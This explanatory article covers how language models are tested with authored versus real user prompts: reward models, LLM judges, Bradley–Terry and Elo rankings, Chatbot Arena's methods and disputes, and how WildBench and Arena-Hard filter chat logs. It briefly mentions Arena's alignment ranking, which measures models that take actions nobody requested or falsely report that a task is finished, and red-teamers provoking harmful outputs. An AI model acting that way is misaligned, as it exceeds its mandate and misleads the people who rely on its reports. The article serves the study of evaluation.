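# Real user prompts versus authored prompts in testing language models and reward models

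## Prompts written for a test and prompts sent by users

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, respond to prompts, which can include questions, instructions and pasted text. Researchers test a model by giving it a set of prompts and grading its responses. The prompts can be authored prompts, which crowdworkers, researchers or other models write for a dataset or test, or user prompts, which come from the logs of a chatbot that people were using for their own purposes. If the two kinds differ enough, a model can do well on one and poorly on the other.

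*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) compares an authored prompt with one sent by a user. The authored prompt, from AlpacaEval, a widely used test of 805 prompts, asks for the capital of Australia. The other comes from a user of a free chatbot who wanted to publish an open-source business simulation game and asked for the project's complete file structure. The game had to be playable in a computer terminal and as realistic as possible, with no fixed values because real life has none. Unlike the question about Australia, this request has no single right answer, and the user may need hours of work to find out whether the response was useful.

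Lin and colleagues chose these examples for contrast, and neither is quite typical. AlpacaEval also includes a request to turn Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech into a rap song. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), the paper that assembled the 805 prompts, prints this request as one of its samples.

### Preference pairs, reward models and judges

Unlike a question about a capital city, a request for a game design has no answer key, so graders compare responses to it. A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better response. Dubois and colleagues write it as (x, y₀, y₁, z), where x is the prompt, y₀ and y₁ are the responses, and z is 0 or 1, depending on which response is labeled better. They assume that the labels follow, with some noise, from a reward R(x, y), which represents how good people find response y to prompt x and can't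 be observed directly. The noise is considerable, since human annotators in their study agreed with one another 66% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

A reward model is meant to estimate R. Developers train a language model on many preference pairs so that it takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, higher for responses that people would probably prefer. They then use that number as the reward in training a second model, the one that will talk to users. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) described how the AI company Anthropic did this. They added that the scores can predict what users will prefer only if the crowdworkers who supplied the pairs represent those users well.

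Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so many tests rely on an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade responses. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes judges that compare two responses, score a single response, or grade using a reference answer. The best judge in the paper, GPT-4, matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other.

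The models used as judges in 2023 also had clear faults. When the researchers swapped the order of two very similar responses, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. When a list in an answer was padded with a reworded copy of itself, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded answer in 91% of trials, against 9% for GPT-4. On ten math questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgments, but in only 3 of 20 when it had a reference solution. Newer models have replaced all of these judges, but later tests still take precautions, commonly showing each pair in both orders.

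### From wins to a ranking

A pile of pairwise wins is not yet a ranking. The Bradley–Terry model turns it into one by giving each competitor a single strength score and assuming that only the difference between two scores matters:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Here a and b are the strengths of models A and B. Equal strengths give a probability of one half. If A wins 75 of 100 comparisons with B, the formula fits that record when a − b equals ln(75/25), or about 1.10. If B beats a third model, C, two times out of three, b − c is ln 2, or about 0.69. Adding the differences gives a − c ≈ 1.79, so the formula predicts that A would beat C 86% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. Because each model has only one score, the formula cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

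The same curve relates a reward model's scores to people's choices. If two responses differ in score by Δ, people should choose the higher-scoring one with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)). Bai and colleagues checked this and found a very close fit for a model trained only on helpfulness data. They also converted score differences to Elo points, the scale used in chess, by multiplying by about 174. A's lead over B in the example is 191 Elo points.

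Researchers often want to know whether a cheap automatic test ranks models as people do. They usually take the human scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better response, and correlate them with the test's scores. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line when one set of scores is plotted against the other. It runs from −1 to 1 and is affected by the size of the gaps between models. Spearman correlation first replaces each score with its rank, so only the order counts.

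Four models might have Arena scores of 1000, 1100, 1200 and 1300 and test scores of 10, 12, 15 and 60. The order is the same in both lists, so the Spearman correlation is 1. The Pearson correlation is 0.83, because the jump from 15 to 60 makes the relationship far from linear. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) objects that both correlations can be high for a test that cannot confidently tell two similar models apart.

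### Where the prompts come from

Crowdworkers wrote the prompts in Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. Bai and colleagues recruited US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and others on the freelancing site Upwork, and asked them to chat with a model about any task that can be done with text. At each turn the worker saw two responses, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation. For the harmlessness data, workers tried to provoke the model into bad behavior and chose the more harmful response.

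When the researchers first reviewed the workforce, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers decided whom to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied the dialogues were. They also discouraged repetition, which they thought may have pushed experienced workers toward esoteric subjects. These terms give workers a reason to think up interesting questions, which a user with a real problem, such as a broken spreadsheet, doesn't need to do.

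To build MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues picked eight categories that they considered common in user prompts, including writing, math, coding and roleplay, and wrote ten questions for each. Every question has a second turn that builds on the first. In one, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. The rewrite is a good test of whether a model follows instructions, but few people writing a travel blog would need it.

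AlpacaEval combines five existing test sets to resemble real user prompts. Dubois and colleagues had such prompts from a public demo of their Alpaca model but could not release them for privacy reasons. The combined set contains 252 prompts from Self-Instruct, 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 80 from Vicuna. Model rankings on this set correlated highly with rankings on the private prompts.

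Most but not all of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts are authored. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) describes the Koala portion, a fifth of the total, as authentic conversational queries. Lin and colleagues mark both AlpacaEval and MT-Bench as lacking real users, while Li and colleagues call both "mixed". "Mixed" seems fairer for AlpacaEval, but Lin and colleagues' label seems fairer for MT-Bench, whose creators wrote the questions themselves.

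Two large public logs supply most of the user prompts in this literature. For WildChat, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with no account needed, to anyone who agreed to share the transcripts. They collected about a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses between April 2023 and May 2024. For LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected a million conversations with 25 models between April and August 2023 on the website that hosts Chatbot Arena. WildBench takes its 1,024 prompts from WildChat, and Arena-Hard, built by Li and colleagues, takes its 500 from Chatbot Arena.

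The people in these logs used the models for different reasons. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) treat WildChat users as doing daily tasks and LMSYS-Chat-1M users as evaluating models. They describe the LMSYS conversations as shorter, with more edge cases and ill-defined tasks. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) also describes the LMSYS conversations as evaluation sessions in which users probe and compare models.

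LMSYS-Chat-1M includes conversations from the website's ordinary single-model chat as well as from its random pairings of models. Nearly half of the million conversations are with one model, Vicuna-13B, and Zheng and colleagues attribute its lead to its being the site's default. Random pairing among 25 models would be unlikely to produce such a share, so a large part of the log probably comes from people who opened the page and started typing, and nobody recorded what they wanted. WildChat is skewed too, since it attracted people who were willing to give up their transcripts for free access to GPT-4.

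### Length, complexity and subject

Lin and colleagues measured four of these tests, counting only the latest user message as the query.

| Test | Source of prompts | Prompts | Turns | Average query length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | Mostly authored | 805 | 1 | 165 |
| MT-Bench | Authored | 80 | 2 | 202 |
| Arena-Hard | User prompts, filtered | 500 | 1 | 406 |
| WildBench | User prompts, filtered | 1,024 | Up to 5 | 979 |

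The average WildBench input grows to 3,402 characters when the earlier conversation is included. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate the complexity of prompts from 1 to 5, and WildBench's longer prompts also scored higher, averaging 4.31 compared with 3.85 for MT-Bench.

Arena-Hard and WildBench both filtered user prompts for difficulty, so neither represents raw traffic. In unfiltered logs, user prompts are not always longer on average than authored ones. Zheng and colleagues found an average of 19 tokens (words or word fragments) per prompt in Anthropic's crowdworker data and 70 in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Zhao and colleagues found an average of 296 in WildChat, but also 110 in Dolly, a set of prompts written by experts, which is well above the LMSYS-Chat-1M figure. WildChat prompt lengths have a standard deviation of 1,609 tokens, so a minority of very long messages, presumably pasted documents,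 must be raising the average.

The number of turns does not separate the two kinds at all. Anthropic's conversations average 2.3 turns, LMSYS-Chat-1M 2.0 and WildChat 2.5.

Much of the complexity also comes from the filter. Liu and colleagues scored random samples from both logs on seven qualities, including specificity, domain knowledge and creativity, and did the same for LIMA, a dataset for training models to follow instructions. The average scores were nearly identical, at 0.311 for LMSYS-Chat-1M, 0.314 for WildChat and 0.316 for LIMA. For complexity, LMSYS-Chat-1M scored 0.052 and WildChat 0.076, higher than LIMA's 0.035, but all three scores are low. Most of what people type to a chatbot is not complex, and the business simulation game is an exception that a filter selected.

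The prompts differ most in subject, and the sets of user prompts differ from each other as much as from the authored sets. Lin and colleagues found that coding makes up about 6% of AlpacaEval, where more than half of the prompts seek information, and over 57% of Arena-Hard. Raw WildChat resembles neither set. Zhao and colleagues sampled 1,000 of its conversations and found that, among the English ones, 61.9% began with a request for help with writing, 6.7% with coding and 6.3% with a factual question. The categories in the two papers do not match exactly, but the share of coding prompts in AlpacaEval, which is mostly authored, is much closer to WildChat's than Arena-Hard's is.

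In LMSYS-Chat-1M, by contrast, most questions were about coding and software when Zheng and colleagues sorted the English prompts into 20 clusters. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for exploring both logs, identifies a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and a cluster in WildChat where people asked for prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

In *MixEval*, Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024) compared the logs with a broader baseline of questions extracted from a large web crawl. The prompts closest to that baseline came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations shared by ChatGPT users. Prompts from the Chatbot Arena website were more technical, and those in Arena-Hard were even more technical. Ni and colleagues attribute the difference between ShareGPT and Chatbot Arena to the site's users, and the difference between Chatbot Arena and Arena-Hard to the way Li and colleagues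 selected hard prompts. A test made up entirely of user prompts can therefore still differ greatly from what most people ask.

User logs also contain toxic material, which people writing prompts for a test seldom produce unless asked to, as Anthropic asked its crowdworkers. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, mostly for sexual content, and 3.08% in a sample of LMSYS-Chat-1M. It flagged 0.53% in Open Assistant, where volunteers and other contributors wrote the prompts, and almost none in Dolly. Lin and colleagues excluded toxic conversations from WildBench, along with everything not in English. Only 53% of the turns in WildChat are in English.

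Despite these differences, the user prompts seem to include most of what the authored sets contain. Zhao and colleagues tested this by training copies of the same small model, Llama-2 7B, on the opening prompts of different datasets and measuring how well each copy predicted the prompts in the others. The copy trained on WildChat predicted Open Assistant and ShareGPT prompts better than any other copy except those trained on those two datasets, and it came close to the best on Alpaca and Dolly. This is evidence of coverage, but it does not show that a model's score on WildChat prompts would match its score on authored ones, because a score also depends on how many prompts of each sort the test contains.

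Most of these prompts are now old. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, from September 2026, analyzes LMSYS conversations from 2023. People's requests change with what models can do. Lin and colleagues, for example, attribute the length of WildBench queries partly to GPT-4-Turbo, which could take in far longer texts than its predecessors. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses newer material, an enlarged WildChat that runs to July 2025 and logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, but the Microsoft logs are not open to other researchers. The later months of the enlarged WildChat show huge spikes in daily conversations and IP addresses, and much of this activity is not conversation. One round of cleaning removed 677,000 conversations from just 3,099 addresses, an average of more than 200 each. LMSYS-Chat-1M has a milder version of this problem, with clusters of near-identical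 prompts that Zheng and colleagues suspect came from scripts. Anyone building a test from recent public logs therefore has to separate human users from automated ones first.

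## How Chatbot Arena turns user votes into a ranking

Other benchmarks are usually judged against Chatbot Arena, so any weakness in it also affects the comparison of authored and user prompts. LMSYS, a research group that began at the University of California, Berkeley, opened the site in 2023. A company now runs it under the name Arena.

One visitor to the site asked how to mix a hydroponic nutrient solution for lettuce at home, including the precise amount of each nutrient. In a "battle", the site sends a prompt like this to two models it chooses and shows the responses side by side, as Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation with both and then votes for one of them, declares a tie, or marks both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that voters therefore cannot judge a model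 by its reputation.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, say they asked users to compare responses rather than grade them because it is hard to get so many people to use the same grading scale. They suggest no prompts, hoping that users will bring their own. A keyword filter removes conversations that mention a model or its maker, since a response that names its developer would tell voters whose model they are judging.

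### From votes to scores

The Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. This model doesn't account for ties, so the site counts each win as two wins and each tie as one win and one loss. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes this method. The site then converts each language model's estimated strength to Elo points. Finally, it shifts all the scores equally, which doesn't change the ranking, so that one reference model, Mixtral 8x7B, has a score of 1,114.

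In Elo points, where a lead of 400 means odds of ten to one, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B) / 400))

For a 50-point lead, this gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.125)), or about 57%. The lower-ranked model would still win about 43 of 100 battles, counting each tie as half a win. A 100-point lead corresponds to 64% and a 200-point lead to 76%.

Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so the Arena publishes a 95% confidence interval with it. The ranking code is public, and its *arena-rank* page on the software repository PyPI includes sample output for models from 2025. The table shows the top five, and its last column applies the Arena's current rule for ties to these five models alone.

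| Model | Score | 95% interval | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1124 | 1118–1131 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March preview) | 1098 | 1082–1114 | 2–5 |
| Grok 4 | 1093 | 1078–1108 | 2–5 |
| o3 | 1079 | 1073–1086 | 2–5 |
| ChatGPT-4o (March 2025) | 1078 | 1071–1085 | 2–5 |

In November 2025, Arena introduced this rule for calculating a model's best and worst possible ranks. The best is one more than the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. The worst is one more than the number of other models whose intervals extend above the lower end of its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro is clearly first in the sample, but the votes are not enough to determine the order of the other four, even though the second and fifth are 20 points apart.

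### Style control

In 2024 the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high on the Arena, and Claude models ranked lower than many people's experience suggested. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) tested whether the look of the responses was responsible. Style control adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄)))

Each z measures how the two responses differ in one feature: length in tokens, or the number of headers, bold phrases or lists. LMSYS divides the difference between the two values by their sum, then normalizes the result. Before normalization, the length difference is 0.02 for responses of 500 and 520 tokens and 0.33 for responses of 20 and 40 tokens. The regression estimates the weights g together with the model strengths. If longer responses tend to win whichever model writes them, the regression attributes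 that advantage to length instead of to the models' strengths.

Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. If normalizing means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, a response that is one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of battles between equally strong models, roughly the same win rate as a 45-point lead would give.

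With all four terms in place, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. A version of ChatGPT-4o stayed first. LMSYS also counted Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but its table shows that model in 6th place before and after, with a gain of one place on hard prompts.

The adjustment can overcorrect by penalizing a model whose responses are longer because they explain more. LMSYS acknowledges that length and quality may go together, for example when a response to a reasoning question sets out its steps. Separating the effect of length from that of content would take an experiment that varies length while holding content fixed, and LMSYS had only observational data. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji and emotional tone to the controls.

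### Category leaderboards

The operators also compute separate rankings by fitting the scores only to votes on certain prompts. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) describes how Llama-3-70B-Instruct checked more than a million prompts against seven criteria: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. "What is cake" met one criterion and the lettuce question met six. The category contains the prompts that met at least six, about 20% of the total. Users' votes still decide which response wins, since the language model only sorts the prompts.

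The small Llama-3-8B-Instruct ranked about level with an early version of GPT-4 on all English prompts, but well below it on hard ones. Claude 3 Opus moved ahead of Llama-3-70B-Instruct on the hard prompts. Part of the small model's standing evidently came from questions that most models could answer. Chiang and colleagues had found a similar pattern when they used GPT-4-Turbo to judge responses to 30 prompts per topic. GPT-4 beat Llama-2-70B in 97% of comparisons on Python game programming but only 53% on movie recommendations.

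The sorting of prompts into categories is imperfect. According to Arena's *Definitions, Methods, and Insights*, the model that identifies creative writing prompts found 97% of those that GPT-4o-mini had labeled creative, but a third of its picks did not have that label. The category rankings correlate fairly highly with one another. Rankings for coding, math and hard prompts are especially similar, while the creative writing ranking differs somewhat from the others. The overall ranking is an average over whatever people ask, and that mix changes. The share of hard prompts has grown since 2023 and also rises during the school year, perhaps because of homework.

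### Who votes, and what they can check

Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest models. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. They also note that the site limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which excludes much work with long documents, and that its users are disproportionately developers, who like puzzles such as counting the r's in "strawberry".

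The person who asked about lettuce presumably did not know the right amount of each nutrient. A voter like this can see which response looks more precise or is easier to follow, but may not notice that one gives a harmful dose. Chiang and colleagues tested how much this matters by having graduate students at Berkeley judge a random sample of 160 battles. The students did not know which models had written the responses, and spent three to five minutes on each pair, checking facts with tools such as search engines.

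The original voters agreed with the students in 73% to 83% of cases, and the students agreed with each other in 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to users who made mistakes or missed factual errors. The missed errors seem to favor the weaker model. GPT-4-Turbo beat Llama-2-13B in 81% of the users' votes but in 89% of one student's and 87% of the other's. The users' win rate corresponds to a lead of about 250 Arena points, and the first student's to about 370.

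This check supports the Arena as a measure of broad differences between models, but it covers only battles between GPT-4-Turbo and two much weaker models. The leading models of 2026 make fewer and subtler errors, which a voter is much less likely to catch in the time it takes to read two responses. A benchmark that ranks such models differently from the Arena is not necessarily wrong, particularly if its grader has a reference answer or can run the code.

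### Private variants and unequal data

Singh and colleagues analyzed data on about two million battles and 243 models and argued that the Arena's policies favored a few large companies. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena. The Arena's operators, whose own reputation was at stake, published a point-by-point reply.

The most serious charge is that companies could privately test several unreleased variants of a model under code names and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such variants from Meta in the months leading up to the release of Llama 4, 10 from Google between January and March 2025, and none from academic labs. The operators replied that any developer may submit as many variants as the system can handle and that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024.

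Picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result even when the variants are equally good. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but their paper gives inconsistent sizes for it, about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. The operators objected that these numbers depend on an arbitrary assumption about how widely scores vary. They estimated an inflation of 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes arrive. Eleven points would raise an expected win rate from 50% to 51.6%.

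Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The operators replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. They are right, but the complaint is that a company allowed to choose can publish the higher score. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097.

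The operators think it is good if the Arena helps companies find their best model. But a winning variant may not be better for users generally if it wins only by matching Arena voters' tastes, rather than by, for example, writing better code.

A company also receives more user prompts when its models appear in more battles, because the Arena sends each prompt to the companies whose models respond to it. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. The operators objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of battles, which is close to the 38.6% total for Singh and colleagues' two open categories. The operators also said that they show the best models more often to make the site more pleasant to use.

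Singh and colleagues found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps the score it earned on the prompts users sent while it was active. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through, as the mix of tasks shifted, changed the final ranking.

The operators promised to mark retired models and to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants. If a developer tested more than ten at once, the operators would label the published score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a ban on withdrawing scores and a limit on private variants, such as three at a time.

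### Training on Arena data

To measure how much access to Arena data helps a model, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model. Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples, and the rest came from Cohere's usual mixture of instruction data. All three copies were trained for the same number of steps. GPT-4o then compared each copy's responses with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard, the set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users.

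| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains do not carry over to tasks outside the Arena. MMLU is a weak test of that, because training on conversations is unlikely to teach a model more law or chemistry. Testing the copies on user prompts from another chatbot would have shown whether they had become better at helping people in general or only at answering Arena prompts.

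The operators objected that the experiment used an LLM judge and a fixed set of prompts, so it cannot show that a model would gain as much in live voting. That is a fair objection about the size of the effect, but 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. A company with one month's prompts therefore has some of the next month's in advance, which live prompts were supposed to prevent.

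### Llama 4 Maverick

The dispute over tuning for the Arena had a public example weeks before the paper appeared. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, its announcement, quoted on software developer Simon Willison's blog, advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model. People could not download this version, a difference Meta had disclosed in fine print, according to a report in The Verge excerpted in Tsai's *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks*.

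The operators released more than 2,000 of the model's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the winning responses as long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customized versions. The operators still said that Meta should have made clearer that it had tuned this version to human preference, and they changed their policies.

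They then added the downloadable version, which ranked below the older GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reproduces a social media post that lists it in 32nd place. Real users with real prompts had liked the tuned version, so the votes were genuine, but people could learn little from its score about the model Meta had released.

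### How few votes can change first place

Huang and colleagues asked how many votes someone would have to remove to change the top of the ranking. Their method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, deletes the most influential votes and refits the scores to confirm the result. Deleting two votes from a set of 57,477 Arena votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In both deleted votes, the model originally in second place had lost to one ranked 43rd or lower. Such an upset moves a Bradley–Terry score more than an expected result does.

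The ranking from human votes on MT-Bench, a set of 80 authored questions, was much harder to change. Changing the top model required deleting 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that careful prompts and expert graders may be responsible. An explanation at least as likely is that their MT-Bench data covers only six models, with GPT-4 and Claude-v1 at the top, while the Arena's leaders were two versions of the same model. A ranking of professional basketball teams, based on game results instead of votes, was also fragile by this measure, since removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team.

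This fragility matters more for headlines about which model is first than for a benchmark that compares its whole ranking with the Arena's, since swapping two nearly equal models barely changes the correlation. Deliberate manipulation is more worrying. Huang and colleagues cite Min and colleagues (2025), who showed that a few hundred rigged votes among about 1.7 million could significantly change the top rankings.

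### The Arena in late 2026

The project became a company called LMArena in 2025 and changed its name to Arena on January 28, 2026. Its legal name is Arena Intelligence Inc. Its private investors include the University of California's investment arm, which co-led a $150 million round in January, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). Arena raised another $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

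Individuals still use the site for free. The company earns money by selling evaluations to businesses and AI developers, and *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that this revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million. Arena now sells services to companies whose models it ranks, a conflict of interest that the 2023 university project did not have.

In June Arena counted more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly users. Its text leaderboard descends from the original ranking, and it now has others for web development, agents, search, documents and vision, as well as several for generating and editing images and video. In October it added a ranking for alignment, meaning whether models behave as people intend. The ranking covers whether a model takes actions nobody requested, attributes statements or facts to the wrong source, or falsely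 reports that it has finished a task. In the preliminary results, several OpenAI models were near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable was ninth.

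## How WildBench and Arena-Hard are built from chat logs

A developer who has trained twenty versions of a model can't wait for thousands of Arena votes on each. WildBench and Arena-Hard are cheaper tests that use a fixed set of user prompts from chat logs and an LLM judge in place of the voters. Grading one model cost between about $5 and $25 in 2024. Many of the prompts people send to a chatbot are too easy or too vague to distinguish between good models, so both benchmarks exclude nearly all the prompts in the logs. How well the remaining prompts represent users depends on how they were selected.

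### From a million conversations to 1,024 tasks

Lin and colleagues started with about a million conversations from WildChat. They removed queries shorter than 10 tokens or longer than 3,000, toxic conversations, anything not in English, and conversations of more than five turns, which tend to change topic. To find near-duplicates, they used SentenceBERT, a small language model, to turn each query into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They counted queries as duplicates if the cosine similarity of their vectors was above 0.9, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

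WildBench then kept only the last conversation from each device, so a person who asked for fifty stories counts once. WildChat averages about five conversations per IP address, so this rule alone probably removed most of the log.

The length limit also excludes the simplest questions. AlpacaEval's question about the capital of Australia is roughly seven tokens long, so the filter would have removed it if it had appeared in WildChat.

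Next, GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus analyzed the knowledge and reasoning that each task required and rated its difficulty on a five-point scale. Lin and colleagues dropped a task only if all three models rated it "easy" or "very easy". They then drew 1,500 of the remaining tasks at random so that the mix of categories would resemble WildChat's, but removing the easy tasks may have already changed that mix. If those tasks were mostly factual questions, WildBench has a smaller share of such questions than WildChat.

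Finally, human reviewers read GPT-4-Turbo's summaries of what each user wanted and removed tasks that made no sense, leaving 1,024. The WildChat team agreed to keep these tasks out of the public log so that developers wouldn't train on them by accident, although a subset of WildBench itself is public.

More than a fifth of WildBench's tasks have several turns. The tested model receives the earlier turns as WildChat recorded them, including the original GPT model's responses, and writes only the next response. WildBench therefore can't show whether a better model would have solved the user's problem in an earlier turn. In MT-Bench, by contrast, a model continues from its own first response.

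### Checklists and two kinds of score

One WildChat user asked for an essay of more than 1,200 words on how the G20 summit affects the global economy, trade and development, and on the role of young people. The user wanted it to be beautiful and poetic, with an extensive vocabulary, plenty of data and some references to ancient Indian history.

For each task, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus wrote a checklist of 5 to 10 questions, and people then reviewed it. The G20 checklist covers whether the essay exceeds 1,200 words and has the Indian references. It also covers whether the structure is clear and logical, which the user never mentioned.

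The judge is instructed to use the checklist as a guide and to consider other things too, so no formula connects the checklist to the score. *Prosa* (2026), which presents a benchmark made from real chats in Brazilian Portuguese, instead scores responses against yes-or-no criteria. The WildBench checklists seem to help a little. When Lin and colleagues removed them, the correlation between one of their metrics and Arena scores fell from 0.925 to 0.905.

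WildBench's WB-Score metric grades each response on its own. Its other metric, WB-Reward, compares the tested model's response with those of three baseline models: GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-2-70B. GPT-4-Turbo also judges each pair, and the tested model receives +1 if its response is judged much better, +0.5 if slightly better, 0 for a tie, −0.5 if slightly worse and −1 if much worse.

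LLM judges tend to prefer longer responses, so WB-Reward has a length rule. If the winning response is only slightly better but more than K characters longer than the other, the result becomes a tie. Suppose that a model writes a graceful G20 essay of 9,000 characters with very little data in it. With K at 500, the comparisons might go like this:

| Baseline | Length of its essay | Verdict on the tested model | Reward | Reward after length rule |
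|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 9,300 | Slightly worse | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 8,200 | Slightly better | +0.5 | 0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7,000 | Much better | +1 | +1 |
| Average | | | +0.33 | +0.17 |

The slight win over Haiku becomes a tie because the essay is 800 characters longer than Haiku's. The win over Llama stands, despite a difference of 2,000 characters, because the rule doesn't affect decisive wins. GPT-4-Turbo's slight win also stands because its essay is only 300 characters longer.

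The leaderboard averages these rewards over all 1,024 tasks and multiplies by 100. In mid-2024, GPT-4o ranked first with 35.7 before the length rule was applied. This was the average of its scores against the three baselines, which were 1.5 against GPT-4-Turbo, 46.3 against Haiku and 59.3 against Llama. Using only one baseline would have made its lead look very different.

Lin and colleagues tried several values of K and recommend 500 because it gave the highest correlation with Arena scores. That correlation was 0.976, only slightly above the 0.973 they got with no length rule. Arena voters tend to prefer longer responses, so a rule chosen to match their rankings may leave much of the length bias in place. Users of the WildBench leaderboard can set a smaller K if they prefer shorter responses.

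For WB-Score, the judge reads only the tested model's essay, lists its strengths and weaknesses, and gives it a score S from 1 to 10. A 5 or 6 means a fair response with problems such as factual errors or missing information, and a 7 or 8 means a good one that could be better. Lin and colleagues then rescale S to (S − 5) × 2, so that a borderline response gets zero. An essay that gets a 6 because of missing data would have a rescaled score of 2, while an 8 would become 6 and a 3 would become −4.

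The rescaling spreads the scores out but can't change the order of the models. The published scores are evidently also multiplied by ten, since GPT-4o's score of 65.3 corresponds to an average S of about 8.3. A WB-Score run took about ten minutes and cost $5, while WB-Reward cost three to four times as much.

### From 200,000 prompts to 500

LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* introduced Arena-Hard in April 2024, and Li and colleagues later described it in more detail. They started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts. They then converted the remaining prompts into vectors and clustered nearby ones into about 4,000 topics.

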